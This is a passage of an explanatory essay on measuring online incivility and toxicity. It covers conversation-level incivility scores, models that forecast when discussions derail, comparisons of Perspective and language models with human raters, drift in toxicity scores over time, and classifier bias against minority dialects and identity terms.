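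Because the score subtracts civil comments, a long discussion can contain a lot of abuse and still rate as civil. Ten insults from ten people and ninety civil comments from ninety others give 8 − 18 = −10. By this measure, that thread is far more civil than a single unanswered insult, which scores 0.8.

The order of the comments makes no difference either. A quarrel that cools down gets the same score as a friendly exchange that turns into a quarrel, if the numbers of comments and authors match. In *Incivility in Online Discussion as a Collective Phenomenon*, Rains, Coe and colleagues (2025) instead examined sequences in three weeks of comments from an online news community, and distinguished those with persistent incivility from those where it was sporadic or absent.

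The score also depends on the labels. Yu, Blanco and Hong collected about 1.4 million comments from 39 communities on the discussion site Reddit, far too many to label by hand. They trained three classifiers on different hand-labelled collections and counted a comment as uncivil if any of the three flagged it. This misses fewer insults, but a false alarm from any one classifier is enough to mislabel a civil comment. The labels are also binary, so a mild jibe and a threat count the same if both are flagged.

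### Checking the score against human comparisons

People find it hard to say whether a conversation deserves a 1.1 or a 2.1, but they can usually say which of two conversations is more uncivil. Yu, Blanco and Hong therefore paired 500 randomly drawn conversations, and two annotators picked the more uncivil one in each pair. Dropping ten uncertain pairs left 240. The annotators agreed on 194 of these, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.62.

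On those 194 pairs, the score picked the same conversation as the annotators 183 times (kappa 0.89). The share of uncivil comments, the best of the older measures, also did well, with 172 matches (kappa 0.77), eleven fewer than the new score. The test left out the 46 pairs that divided the annotators, presumably the hard ones, so the 0.89 doesn't mean that the score agrees with people better than they agree with each other.

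A year later, Yu, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility*, revised the score to give credit for good behaviour as well as subtracting for bad. They considered four antisocial behaviours: offensive language, explicit hate speech, abusive language and breaking a forum's rules, which they inferred from deleted or removed posts. The four prosocial ones were empathy, following social norms, positiveness and politeness. The revised formula is

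S = αA − βP − (1 − α − β)N

where A, P and N are sums of square roots over users, as before, for antisocial, prosocial and neutral comments.

The behaviours and weights come from a search through tens of thousands of combinations for the one that best matched human comparisons. That combination used three of the antisocial behaviours (all but rule-breaking) and only one of the prosocial ones, positiveness, with α at 0.75 and β at 0.15. The three antisocial behaviours have equal weight, so an insult that only one classifier flags adds 0.25 to the score, and one that all three flag adds 0.75. A positive comment subtracts 0.15 and a neutral one 0.10, so a warm comment lowers the score by only 0.05 more than a neutral one.

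This version reached a kappa of 0.68 with the human verdicts, while two human annotators reached 0.84 with each other. The new test was harder and fairer than the one that gave 0.89, so the lower figure does not mean the score got worse. It used 240 pairs balanced across short, medium and long conversations, and it kept the pairs that annotators had disagreed about, after a verdict was settled for each. However, Yu, Arnold and colleagues tuned the score on the same pairs that they report, so 0.68 is probably slightly too high.

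Most of that agreement comes from the antisocial behaviours. The best kappa with those alone was 0.67, so adding the prosocial ones raised it by just 0.01, and the prosocial ones did poorly by themselves. Combining several kinds of antisocial behaviour helped much more, since no single kind got above 0.60. People asked which conversation is more uncivil seem to look mainly for antisocial behaviour and give little weight to kind words.

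One reason may be that people often don't return kindness. Yu, Arnold and colleagues found that in exchanges where two users each wrote to the other at least twice, it was common for one to behave well while the other did not. They also found that 4,537 users who had received both prosocial and antisocial comments came back to the conversation more often after an antisocial one. A forum that measured success by how often people return would therefore reward antisocial comments over prosocial ones.

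### Low, medium and high incivility

Both studies recommend using the scores only for comparison and sort conversations into three levels by rank. The quarter with the highest scores counts as high incivility, the quarter with the lowest as low, and the rest as medium. Because some scores are tied, the groups are not exactly a quarter or half of the conversations.

| Level | Approximate share | Scores in the 2024 study | Scores in the 2025 study |
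|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | above 0.22, up to 16.26 | above 0, up to 7.81 |
| Medium | 50% | above −0.20, up to 0.22 | above −0.10, up to 0 |
| Low | 25% | −48.76 to −0.20 | −16.38 to −0.10 |

The levels are relative, so any collection sorted this way has a "high" quarter, even if everyone in it is polite. In the 2025 study, a single neutral comment with nothing after it scores −0.10 and so counts as low incivility, as does a long, friendly discussion. "Medium" doesn't mean moderately rude, because 92.1 per cent of the replies at that level had no follow-up at all. Those replies make up about 47 per cent of all the replies in the study.

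Silence scores 0, so it ranks between a civil conversation and an uncivil one. This is a defensible compromise, but the score is the same whether a reply settled the matter, went unread, or was so vicious that everyone left.

### Forecasting the level from a single reply

A score that needs the finished conversation comes too late to help a moderator, or someone choosing between two draft replies to a hateful comment. Both studies therefore trained a classifier based on RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, to predict the level in advance. It reads the hateful comment and one reply, and returns a probability for each of the three levels. During training, the correct level comes from the conversation that followed, which the classifier never reads. Its predictions can also serve as a reward when training a language model to write replies.

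The best version in the 2025 study had an F1 of 0.51, weighted by the size of each level, while always answering "medium" would get 0.35. In the 2024 study, the best version scored 0.52 and the same baseline 0.32. In the later study, using the reply alone gave 0.47, and adding the hateful comment gave 0.49. The rest of the improvement came from extra training on related tasks, such as recognising whether one comment agrees with another or attacks it. Yu, Arnold and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored at most 0.42, but that model dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

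The classifier assigned the right level to 53 per cent of replies, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 52 per cent. But always answering "medium" would miss every reply followed by high or low incivility, and the classifier finds some of them. The version whose errors the researchers studied found about half of those followed by high incivility but only 17 per cent of those followed by low incivility. When it predicted "low", it was right about a third of the time, so it would be little help in picking out replies that lead to civil discussion.

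Replies with extreme scores are easier to classify. When Yu, Blanco and Hong kept only the replies with the top and bottom 5 per cent of scores, a classifier told the two groups apart with an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for the top and bottom 20 per cent. Replies that preceded more uncivil conversations tended to be longer and to contain more negations, question marks, angry words and uses of "you". These are correlations, so deleting "you" from a reply wouldn't necessarily make the conversation more civil. People may write that way because the quarrel is already heated.

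Rhetorical questions were the most common source of error in both studies, appearing in about a quarter of the mistakes examined, and sarcasm was also frequent. Other mistakes came from replies whose tone didn't match what followed. One user civilly told another that calling people cancer was going too far and added "Mind rule 4, please", but a highly uncivil conversation followed. Some abusive replies were followed by calm. The task may also be hard because what happens next depends partly on who is reading, and two comments contain little information about that.

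All of these conversations begin with hate speech. For political discussion more broadly, Gao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *A Crisis of Civility?*, measured vulgarity, name-calling, aspersions and stereotypes in over 40 million Reddit comments. Conversations that started out uncivil tended to become more uncivil in the responses. The study doesn't establish that the opening caused this, because a bitter topic could make both the opening and the responses rude. The researchers also found that different kinds of incivility had different effects on how people took part afterwards, which a single incivility score would hide.

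### Forecasting when a conversation will break down

Related research tries to predict whether a conversation that is still civil will end in a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced this task, using discussions between Wikipedia editors. The researchers compared the opening exchanges of conversations that later turned into attacks with those of conversations that stayed civil. They found that direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were significantly more common at the start of the conversations that ended in attacks. A question like "Why did you delete this?" contains no insult, and a toxicity classifier might well give it a low score, but it puts the other person on the defensive.

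A forecast from the opening exchange can't take account of what people say next. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) built CRAFT, a model that updates its forecast after every comment. They first trained it to produce the next reply in many unlabelled conversations, so that it would learn how discussions usually unfold, and then trained it to predict attacks. It raises an alarm as soon as the estimated probability of an attack passes a threshold. Waiting for another comment provides more evidence, but nobody knows how long a conversation will last, and the next comment may be the attack.

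Pretrained language models soon outperformed CRAFT. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, got better results with one and also tried training it on unfinished conversations so that it would predict derailment earlier. This worked with a small drop in F1 when the labels were good, but it seriously hurt performance when they were noisy.

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 models on the same data, because researchers had been testing their models in incompatible ways. The main dataset has 19,578 conversations from Change My View, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Half of the conversations end with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows three of the 13 models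 and a 2026 refinement of the best one.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Share of attacks it warned of | Share of calm conversations with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemma2 9B, a language model from Google | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma2 9B with deferred alarms (2026) | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |

CRAFT correctly predicted more attacks than the others, but it also predicted attacks in more than half of the conversations that stayed calm. Since 2019, models have improved mainly by producing fewer false alarms, and overall accuracy has risen by about eight points.

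Tran and colleagues also tested Gemma2 with only the latest comment at each step, and its accuracy fell from 71.0 to 68.7 per cent. The small drop suggests that much of what these models detect is tension in individual comments. The rest of the conversation seems to matter most for noticing that a quarrel is dying down, because the loss was clearer in a measure they call forecast recovery. This is the percentage of all test conversations in which a model withdraws an alarm and the conversation stays calm, minus the percentage in which it withdraws one before an attack. Gemma2 scored 1.8 with the full conversation and −4.7 with single comments.

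Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, ran the first test of human forecasters and found that people are good at predicting attacks. Nine volunteers read conversations from Change My View one comment at a time and decided after each comment whether to predict an attack. By their second round, they were right about 70 per cent of the time, much like Gemma2. They raised false alarms in only 15.6 per cent of calm conversations, against 36.2 per cent for the model on the same sample, but they missed more of the attacks. With nine people and 84 conversations, the exact figures are uncertain.

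On average, the volunteers raised the alarm when the model's estimated probability of an attack was 0.61, compared with 0.72 for the model's own alarms, so they were not simply more cautious. They seem to have recognised which tense moments would pass. The model's estimate dropped after the next comment in 61 per cent of the cases where the model raised an alarm, but in only 24 per cent of the cases where the volunteers did.

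Kim and colleagues imitated this by having a language model write ten possible next comments whenever the forecaster was about to raise an alarm. If at least eight of them brought the probability of an attack back below the threshold, the forecaster waited. The false alarm rate fell from 34.3 to 26.7 per cent with no loss of accuracy, but the forecaster also missed more attacks. Raising the threshold instead gives a similar but slightly worse trade-off. Even with a threshold chosen using the test data, this simpler approach detected 66.8 per cent of attacks at the same rate of false alarms, compared with 68.4 per cent for the new method.

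Other recent papers represent conversations differently. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) has a language model summarise how a GitHub discussion is developing, then predicts from the summary whether it will turn toxic. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) uses speech acts (what a comment does, such as asking or accusing) to help forecast derailment when training data is scarce or the forum is unfamiliar. Both still use CRAFT as a baseline.

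Forecasters would do worse on a real forum than these figures imply, because far fewer than half of ordinary conversations end in an attack. Suppose 50 in 1,000 do. At the rates for deferred alarms, a moderator would get about 34 correct warnings and 254 false ones, so roughly one warning in eight would be right. That may be good enough for deciding which threads to read first, but it is a poor basis for intervening in a conversation. In an earlier user study that Kim and colleagues cite, 62 per cent of participants reported false alarms as a common problem.

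## How well the scores match human judgements of incivility

Conversation scores add up labels on single comments, so any mistakes in those labels carry over to the scores. Researchers look for mistakes by asking people to rate a set of texts and comparing the ratings with the scores. The results vary widely. In one study of tweets, Perspective reached an F1 of 0.88 against human coders, and in another it never got above 0.33. The studies used different texts and definitions, and some of the gap comes from the F1 measure itself.

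### News programmes and politicians' tweets

Jigsaw built Perspective for comment sections, but researchers soon used it to study politics more generally. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) uses toxicity as an acknowledged proxy for incivility and leaves direct measurement to future research. Hartmann and colleagues list other studies that use toxicity scores to measure political incivility without acknowledging that the concepts differ. One of these found rising incivility in 1.3 million tweets posted by members of Congress since 2009, according to *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*, a news item from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

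Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested this kind of use on three American television programmes: *PBS NewsHour*, MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show* and Fox News's *Hannity*. They took transcripts from 17 days in February 2019 when all three aired. One person read each transcript and marked the speaking turns that seemed notably civil or uncivil. The researchers selected 219 excerpts of about 200 words each, some around the marked turns and some at random. Two other people rated each excerpt for rudeness, hostility, quarrelsomeness and agitation. Their average rating runs from 1, the most civil, to 10.

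| Programme | Uncivil turns per episode, according to the reader | Turns per episode that Perspective scored 0.5 or more | Average human rating of excerpts (1–10) | Average Perspective score of excerpts (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* | 4.53 | 6.18 | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* | 1.24 | 0.29 | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| *PBS NewsHour* | 0.29 | 1.41 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

People found *NewsHour* the most civil programme on both measures, while Perspective rated it less civil than Maddow's show on both. The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 for the excerpts and 0.29 for whole transcripts. Human raters agreed more closely with each other, with correlations between pairs of raters ranging from 0.65 to 0.86.

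Perspective underrated the incivility of Maddow's show because much of the show's contempt is sarcastic. In one excerpt, she reports that the president has proposed fireworks for the Fourth of July and predicts that he will next claim to have invented rap music. The human raters gave this 7.63 out of 10, and Perspective gave it 0.10 out of 1. An excerpt from *Hannity* that calls people "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" got 8.13 from the raters and 0.80 from Perspective. Insults like these are common in online comments, so the classifier had many examples to learn from.

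Perspective also overestimated incivility on *NewsHour*, and Hede and colleagues traced this partly to vocabulary. They inserted each of 2,671 words from the programmes into five harmless sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page", and scored the results. Inoffensive words including "killed", "rape", "brain" and several names for social groups pushed at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher. Another 325 words, among them "you", "child" and "Trump", raised the average score noticeably but left every sentence below 0.5. News programmes can hardly avoid such words. Those that pushed a sentence to 0.5 or higher appeared in 196 segments of *NewsHour* and 55 of Maddow's show.

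The excerpts averaged 207 words, so if Perspective's 501-character limit already applied, it scored less than half of the average excerpt. This could account for some of the incivility it missed, but not for the false alarms. Hede and colleagues advise social scientists not to use Perspective to study incivility in political discourse. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one month of three programmes, though results from Twitter also support it.

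Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores with human coding of incivility in tweets by members of Congress. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier would get that F1 if, for example, a third of its flags were correct and it found a third of the uncivil tweets.

The F1 of 0.33 is hard to interpret on its own, because F1 depends on how common incivility is. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of tweets that are uncivil, p, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Since no threshold did better than 0.33, at most about 20 per cent of the tweets can have been uncivil. If the true share was 10 per cent, flagging everything would have scored 0.18, and Perspective's scores were a modest improvement on that.

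A poor classifier can still detect a trend if it makes the same mistakes every year. But its mistakes may change as politicians tweet about different subjects. According to the news item, much of the rise in Congress came from tweets about Donald Trump, whose name raised scores in Hede and colleagues' test. The effect of a single name was small, though, and the later study that scored parliamentarians' tweets with GPT-4.1 also found severe incivility rising across 26 countries. The rise in Congress is probably real, but its size is less certain than one would expect from 1.3 million tweets.

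Rossini tested whether toxicity scores reflect her distinction between incivility and intolerance. *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Bruns, 2024), the media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on her talk, reports that she used more than 18,000 American and 24,000 British tweets about immigration, which students had coded by hand. Profanity and insults got the highest toxicity scores, while discrimination, hostility and character assassination did not score highly. Someone using the scores to find the worst tweets would therefore start with the kinds she considers least dangerous to democracy.

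### Perspective and language models as annotators

The F1 of 0.88 comes from *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (González-Bustamante, 2024), which compared Perspective with 15 language models on 1,000 Spanish-language tweets about protests in Argentina and Chile. Two people coded each tweet as toxic or not, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.94. The language models got the same instructions as the coders. The table shows some of the results.

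| Annotator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.55 | 0.975 | 0.800 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.991 | 0.844 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, an open model | 0.859 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.762 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.70 | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.704 |

Perspective ranked first at a threshold of 0.55 and last at 0.70, with all the language models in between. At 0.70, the default threshold for many researchers, it flagged only tweets that the coders considered toxic, but it missed nearly half of the toxic tweets. Most of the language models flagged too many tweets instead. GPT-4o found 99 per cent of the toxic tweets, but more than a quarter of the tweets it flagged were not toxic.

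Two features of the test favoured Perspective. González-Bustamante gave the coders Perspective's own definition of toxicity, so the test measures how well the service applies that definition, not whether the definition captures incivility. He also drew equal numbers of tweets from each fifth of Perspective's scale, whereas most tweets in an ordinary stream score low. His figures imply that about a fifth of the sampled tweets scoring below 0.55 were toxic, so recall would probably fall in ordinary use, where such low-scoring tweets are more common.

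They also imply that about 53 per cent of the sample was toxic, so flagging every tweet would have produced an F1 of 0.70. Perspective's F1 at the stricter threshold was barely higher. On the congressional tweets, flagging everything could have produced an F1 of no more than 0.33. The two headline figures are therefore a weaker guide than they seem to how Perspective's performance differs between Spanish protesters' tweets and those of American politicians.

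The language models in this test date from 2024 or earlier and have since been superseded. Perspective did worse in an even older comparison. In *Critical Perspectives*, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins built a set of deliberately difficult examples and tested both Perspective and GPT-3 on them, giving GPT-3 an instruction and at most a few examples. They report "troubling shortcomings" in Perspective across several categories of toxic language. GPT-4.1, given a more detailed rubric, later agreed with human coders about as closely as they agreed with each other. A language model's main advantage is that researchers can give it the definition they want to study. González-Bustamante's test didn't measure this advantage because it used Perspective's definition.

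### Whether toxic posts drive people away

All these tests compare the scores with human judgements, but the definition of toxicity also includes a prediction that readers are likely to leave. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment relevant to that prediction. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding text that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective, from a randomly chosen group. It did this for six weeks without telling them.

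The extension hid 7 per cent of the posts, comments and replies that this group would have seen, and the average toxicity of what remained was 73 per cent lower than in the control group. The group spent 1.3 minutes (9.2 per cent) less per day on Facebook and saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there, the opposite of what we would expect if toxicity mainly drove people away. Effects on Twitter and YouTube were generally weaker. The group also spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

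Other evidence supports this. Hartmann and colleagues cite research that found toxic Twitter conversations had larger and deeper reply trees than non-toxic ones. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a similar browser extension for X, which uses a language model to find hostile political posts and move them up or down the feed. According to the news site The Decoder, people whose feeds contained less hostility spent slightly less time on the platform.

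These findings do not rule out that toxicity drives some people away. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited heavy users of social media, so their sample could not include people who had already left because of abuse. Time on Facebook is also a poor measure of whether someone stays in a discussion. The shopkeeper might leave the thread about the high street after the sneer and spend the next hour elsewhere on the site, or stay only to watch the quarrel, and either would count as engagement.

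People might also regret having stayed to read toxic content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues give the example of a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments below them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was some evidence that participants wanted more money to read further posts like a hateful one, but no such effect for a profane one. Participants also found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar harmless post, and the profane one more entertaining. A single toxicity score covers both kinds of post, although readers seem to experience them quite differently.

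In the experiment, hiding toxic content made people's own posts and comments less toxic, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. A forum therefore has a reason to remove toxic posts even if they keep readers on the site. But the definition's prediction that toxic content makes people leave is not reliable as a general rule.

### What a score misses without context

The people who rated Maddow's programme recognised her sarcasm partly because they knew that no president invented rap music. Her wording is harmless, as in the courteous neighbour's remark about tills, and the contempt comes from the situation.

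Quotation causes the opposite error. Hede and colleagues put 65 offensive words into the same five sentences, which only mention the word ("I erased the word WORD from the page"). Perspective scored at least one of the sentences above 0.5 for 54 per cent of the words. The rest never scored above that level, so Perspective wasn't reacting to the words alone, but it often failed to distinguish mentioning an insult from delivering one. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which classifiers made the same mistake with counterspeech and labelled it hateful.

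People also use strong language without directing it at anyone in the discussion. In one *NewsHour* segment, a teacher whose school had suffered a shooting a year earlier called arming teachers the "stupidest" thing she had ever heard. Hede and colleagues judged most of the *NewsHour* segments with offensive words to be civil overall. Among friends, swearing may be a sign of affection. In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) point out that in some cultures profanity can express solidarity or humour, while mild disrespect toward an elder does more damage than open swearing.

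Berezin and colleagues welcome giving the classifier the earlier comments and some information about the speakers, but consider it insufficient. A classifier normally computes a score y from a text x, as y = f(x). Adding the context C gives y = f(x, C), which should improve the predictions but still treats toxicity as a fixed property that the context helps to reveal. They argue that the context is part of what makes the words toxic, and that toxicity should be measured as an event involving a text, a situation and an audience.

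An event e = (x, C, a) consists of a text x, its context C and an audience a, which may be one person or a community. The context includes the earlier discussion, the setting, and the participants' knowledge, culture and relationships. The quantity ν(e), between 0 and 1, is how strongly the audience perceives the text as violating its norms. The quantity σ(e), also between 0 and 1, is how much stress the text causes the audience. An event is toxic when the perceived violation causes stress.

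For the shopkeeper, "It must all look very simple from behind a till" could score high on both. If her brother says the same words while helping her cash up, both might be close to zero. Berezin and colleagues also consider a profane message in Chinese sent to someone who can't read Chinese. They count it as low in toxicity for that recipient, however hostile the sender, because it causes no perceived violation and no stress. They would keep existing classifiers to estimate ν, as long as users state which audience and norms the scores assume.

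Defining toxicity by an audience's reaction explains the failures with quotation and friendly swearing better than a theory of toxic words does. It also brings back the political problem with civility. Defenders of slavery found abolitionist speech offensive, and no doubt many found it stressful, so for that audience it would count as toxic. Berezin and colleagues separate measuring a reaction from deciding whose reactions to combine and what a platform should do about them. This separation is sensible, but it means the measurement can't settle who sets the standard.

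Their paper is a theoretical proposal that would be difficult to apply to a large forum. A researcher can ask a few readers how they felt about a comment, or measure their heart rates, but can't do so for millions of comments a day. Hartmann and colleagues also want a successor to Perspective to take account of speaker and target, but they warn that such a system would hold more personal data about people who are already vulnerable to abuse.

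### Whether the same text keeps its score

A measuring instrument should give the same reading each time it measures the same thing. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) checked whether Perspective does this, using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Its creators had taken 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers test a language model by giving it the prompts and scoring what it writes next.

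Perspective scored the collection before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences with it in February 2023, only about 5,200 of the 25,000 originally in the top quarter still belonged there. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49 per cent reduction, but its own counts give 46 per cent. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

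The drift also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, scored each model's replies when it added the model and kept the result, so models added early had scores from an older version of Perspective than models added later. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored replies for all 37 models. The share of toxic replies changed for 13 models, usually by small amounts, but 24 changed rank because each model's rank also depends on the other models' scores. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent.

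Rescoring only the replies creates another problem. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many took that division from the 2020 scores. Under the newer version, nearly half of the "toxic" prompts no longer counted as toxic, so that group was an easier test than its label suggested. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well as the replies, the models looked more toxic again, especially on the prompts that still counted as toxic.

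These results show that the scores changed, but not whether they got worse. Jigsaw may have corrected old mistakes, and without human ratings of the same sentences we can't tell which version was closer to people's judgements. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the text their models produce, record the date of scoring and rescore earlier results before comparing them with new ones. They also suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts whenever a model is added to a benchmark, to detect drift.

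### The case for the scores

The scores agree with some independent evidence. In *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility*, Hopp, Vargo and colleagues (2020) asked people how often they were uncivil in online political discussions and compared the answers with Perspective's scores for their posts. People who reported more incivility tended to write posts that scored as more uncivil. Two of the four researchers, Dixon and Thain, had helped to build the Wikipedia classifier from which Perspective grew, but there is no obvious reason why the participants' answers would favour it. The agreement suggests that the scores carry information about how people behave, though it doesn't show that they can rank two news programmes correctly.

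A moderator can tolerate more error in a score than a political scientist can. Small errors matter to a political scientist comparing the average civility of two programmes, because they may all point in the same direction and so not cancel out. A moderator deciding which comments to read first only needs the worst ones to tend to score highest. Even in Hede and colleagues' test, only one of the excerpts that people rated as civil or borderline scored above 0.5. Together with the perfect precision at 0.70 on the protest tweets, this suggests that a high score is usually a good reason for a person to look at a comment. A low score is a much weaker reason to ignore one, because sarcastic and politely contemptuous comments also score low.

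Another defence of Perspective is that researchers had no better alternative. Hartmann and colleagues, who are among its severest critics, cite a 2025 evaluation by one of them, Tonneau, and others. It found that Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in realistic conditions but still did better than the academic models. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) introduced an open classifier that was more accurate than Perspective on Civil Comments, a public collection of news comments. These results are compatible, because Civil Comments is a standard test of toxicity, and a model can do well on it but still detect hate speech poorly in realistic settings. The realistic test matters more for a researcher choosing a tool.

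## Whose speech is scored as disrespectful

Perspective's mistakes fell unevenly across groups, which makes them harder for moderators to tolerate than evenly spread ones. Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences that named a minority, used a Black American dialect or were in German, and a low score to a vicious insult in Hindi. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it also missed hateful comments about marginalised groups. The classifier can therefore flag conversation among people in those groups while letting through some of the attacks on them.

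### How an ordinary word raises a score

Suppose a publisher trains a classifier on 10,000 comments, 1,000 of which annotators labeled toxic. The invented counts below show how four words are distributed across the comments.

| Word | Comments containing it | Of these, labelled toxic | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| gay | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Catholic | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| parking | 400 | 20 | 5% |
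| All comments | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

"Idiot" appears mostly in toxic comments because it is nearly always an insult, whereas "gay" does because people in this collection mostly used the word while abusing somebody. Treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity still reduces the classifier's errors, so training reinforces it. With only 20 harmless examples, the classifier has little chance to learn that the surrounding insults made the other 30 toxic. As a result, a resident who writes "I'm gay and I've shopped here for years" gets a higher toxicity score than one who mentions being Catholic.

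Jigsaw's own researchers found that early versions of their classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues trained the classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) counted 868 comments containing the word in the data that Dixon and colleagues released, and 57.4 per cent of them were labelled toxic. Even if all of those labels were correct, a classifier trained on the data would still learn to associate the word itself with toxicity.

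### Dialect and the people who judge it

The labels themselves are suspect when the text is in dialect. African-American English (AAE) is a group of dialects used by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" a score below 0.10. AAE speakers understand the first sentence as harmless.

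The researchers examined two existing collections of labelled tweets (about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets). They used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English. The higher this estimate, the more often annotators had called the tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one). These correlations could partly reflect how the tweets were chosen, since the smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database.

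Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3 per cent of the AAE tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of such tweets in English typical of white users. With the larger collection, the rates for "abusive" were 26.0 and 4.5 per cent. These figures may understate the problem, because the test counted the classifier as correct when it agreed with annotators who had wrongly called a harmless AAE tweet offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of Twitter data.

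Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets to find out whether annotators were misreading African American English (AAE). Some annotators saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were asked to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the annotators were white. Those who saw only the text judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of their answers. This fell to 33.1 per cent with the dialect information and 30.1 per cent with the prompt about race. The prompts may have helped annotators understand the tweets or, as the researchers acknowledge, made them anxious not to seem prejudiced.

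*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a later study, casts some doubt on recruiting more Black annotators as a remedy. In it, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Conservatives and people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call those posts racist, but the correlations were below 0.1.

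Beliefs mattered much more for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. Participants who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs tended to find these posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who thought hate speech harmful tended to find them more racist (0.53). For posts that swore without insulting anyone, participants who valued tradition tended to be more offended (0.25). Classifiers trained on labels from two groups of annotators can therefore differ considerably, even when both groups follow the same instructions.

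In a second study, the researchers compared Perspective's scores with 173 people's ratings of 571 posts. For the anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of participants high in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of participants low in them. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers call this part a pilot, and it is slim evidence that Perspective's scores reflected any group's ideology.

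### What a majority vote removes

Even a diverse group of annotators can leave a minority with little influence. Black participants made up 13 per cent of the 641 people in the first study. If five people drawn at random from such a pool vote on each comment, Black annotators will be in the majority for only about 2 per cent of comments. If a remark offends every Black annotator and nobody else, the majority label will nearly always be "not toxic", and the classifier will learn to label it that way.

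A fraction label, which records the share of annotators who object, keeps some of this information. But the remark's average label would be only 0.13, well below any usual threshold, so a classifier that predicted that number perfectly would still not flag the remark.

Majority voting also disadvantages dialect speakers. If most annotators mistake a dialect expression for abuse, they outvote the few who understand it, whose correct judgement then counts as an error in training.

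### Reclaimed slurs and borrowed insults

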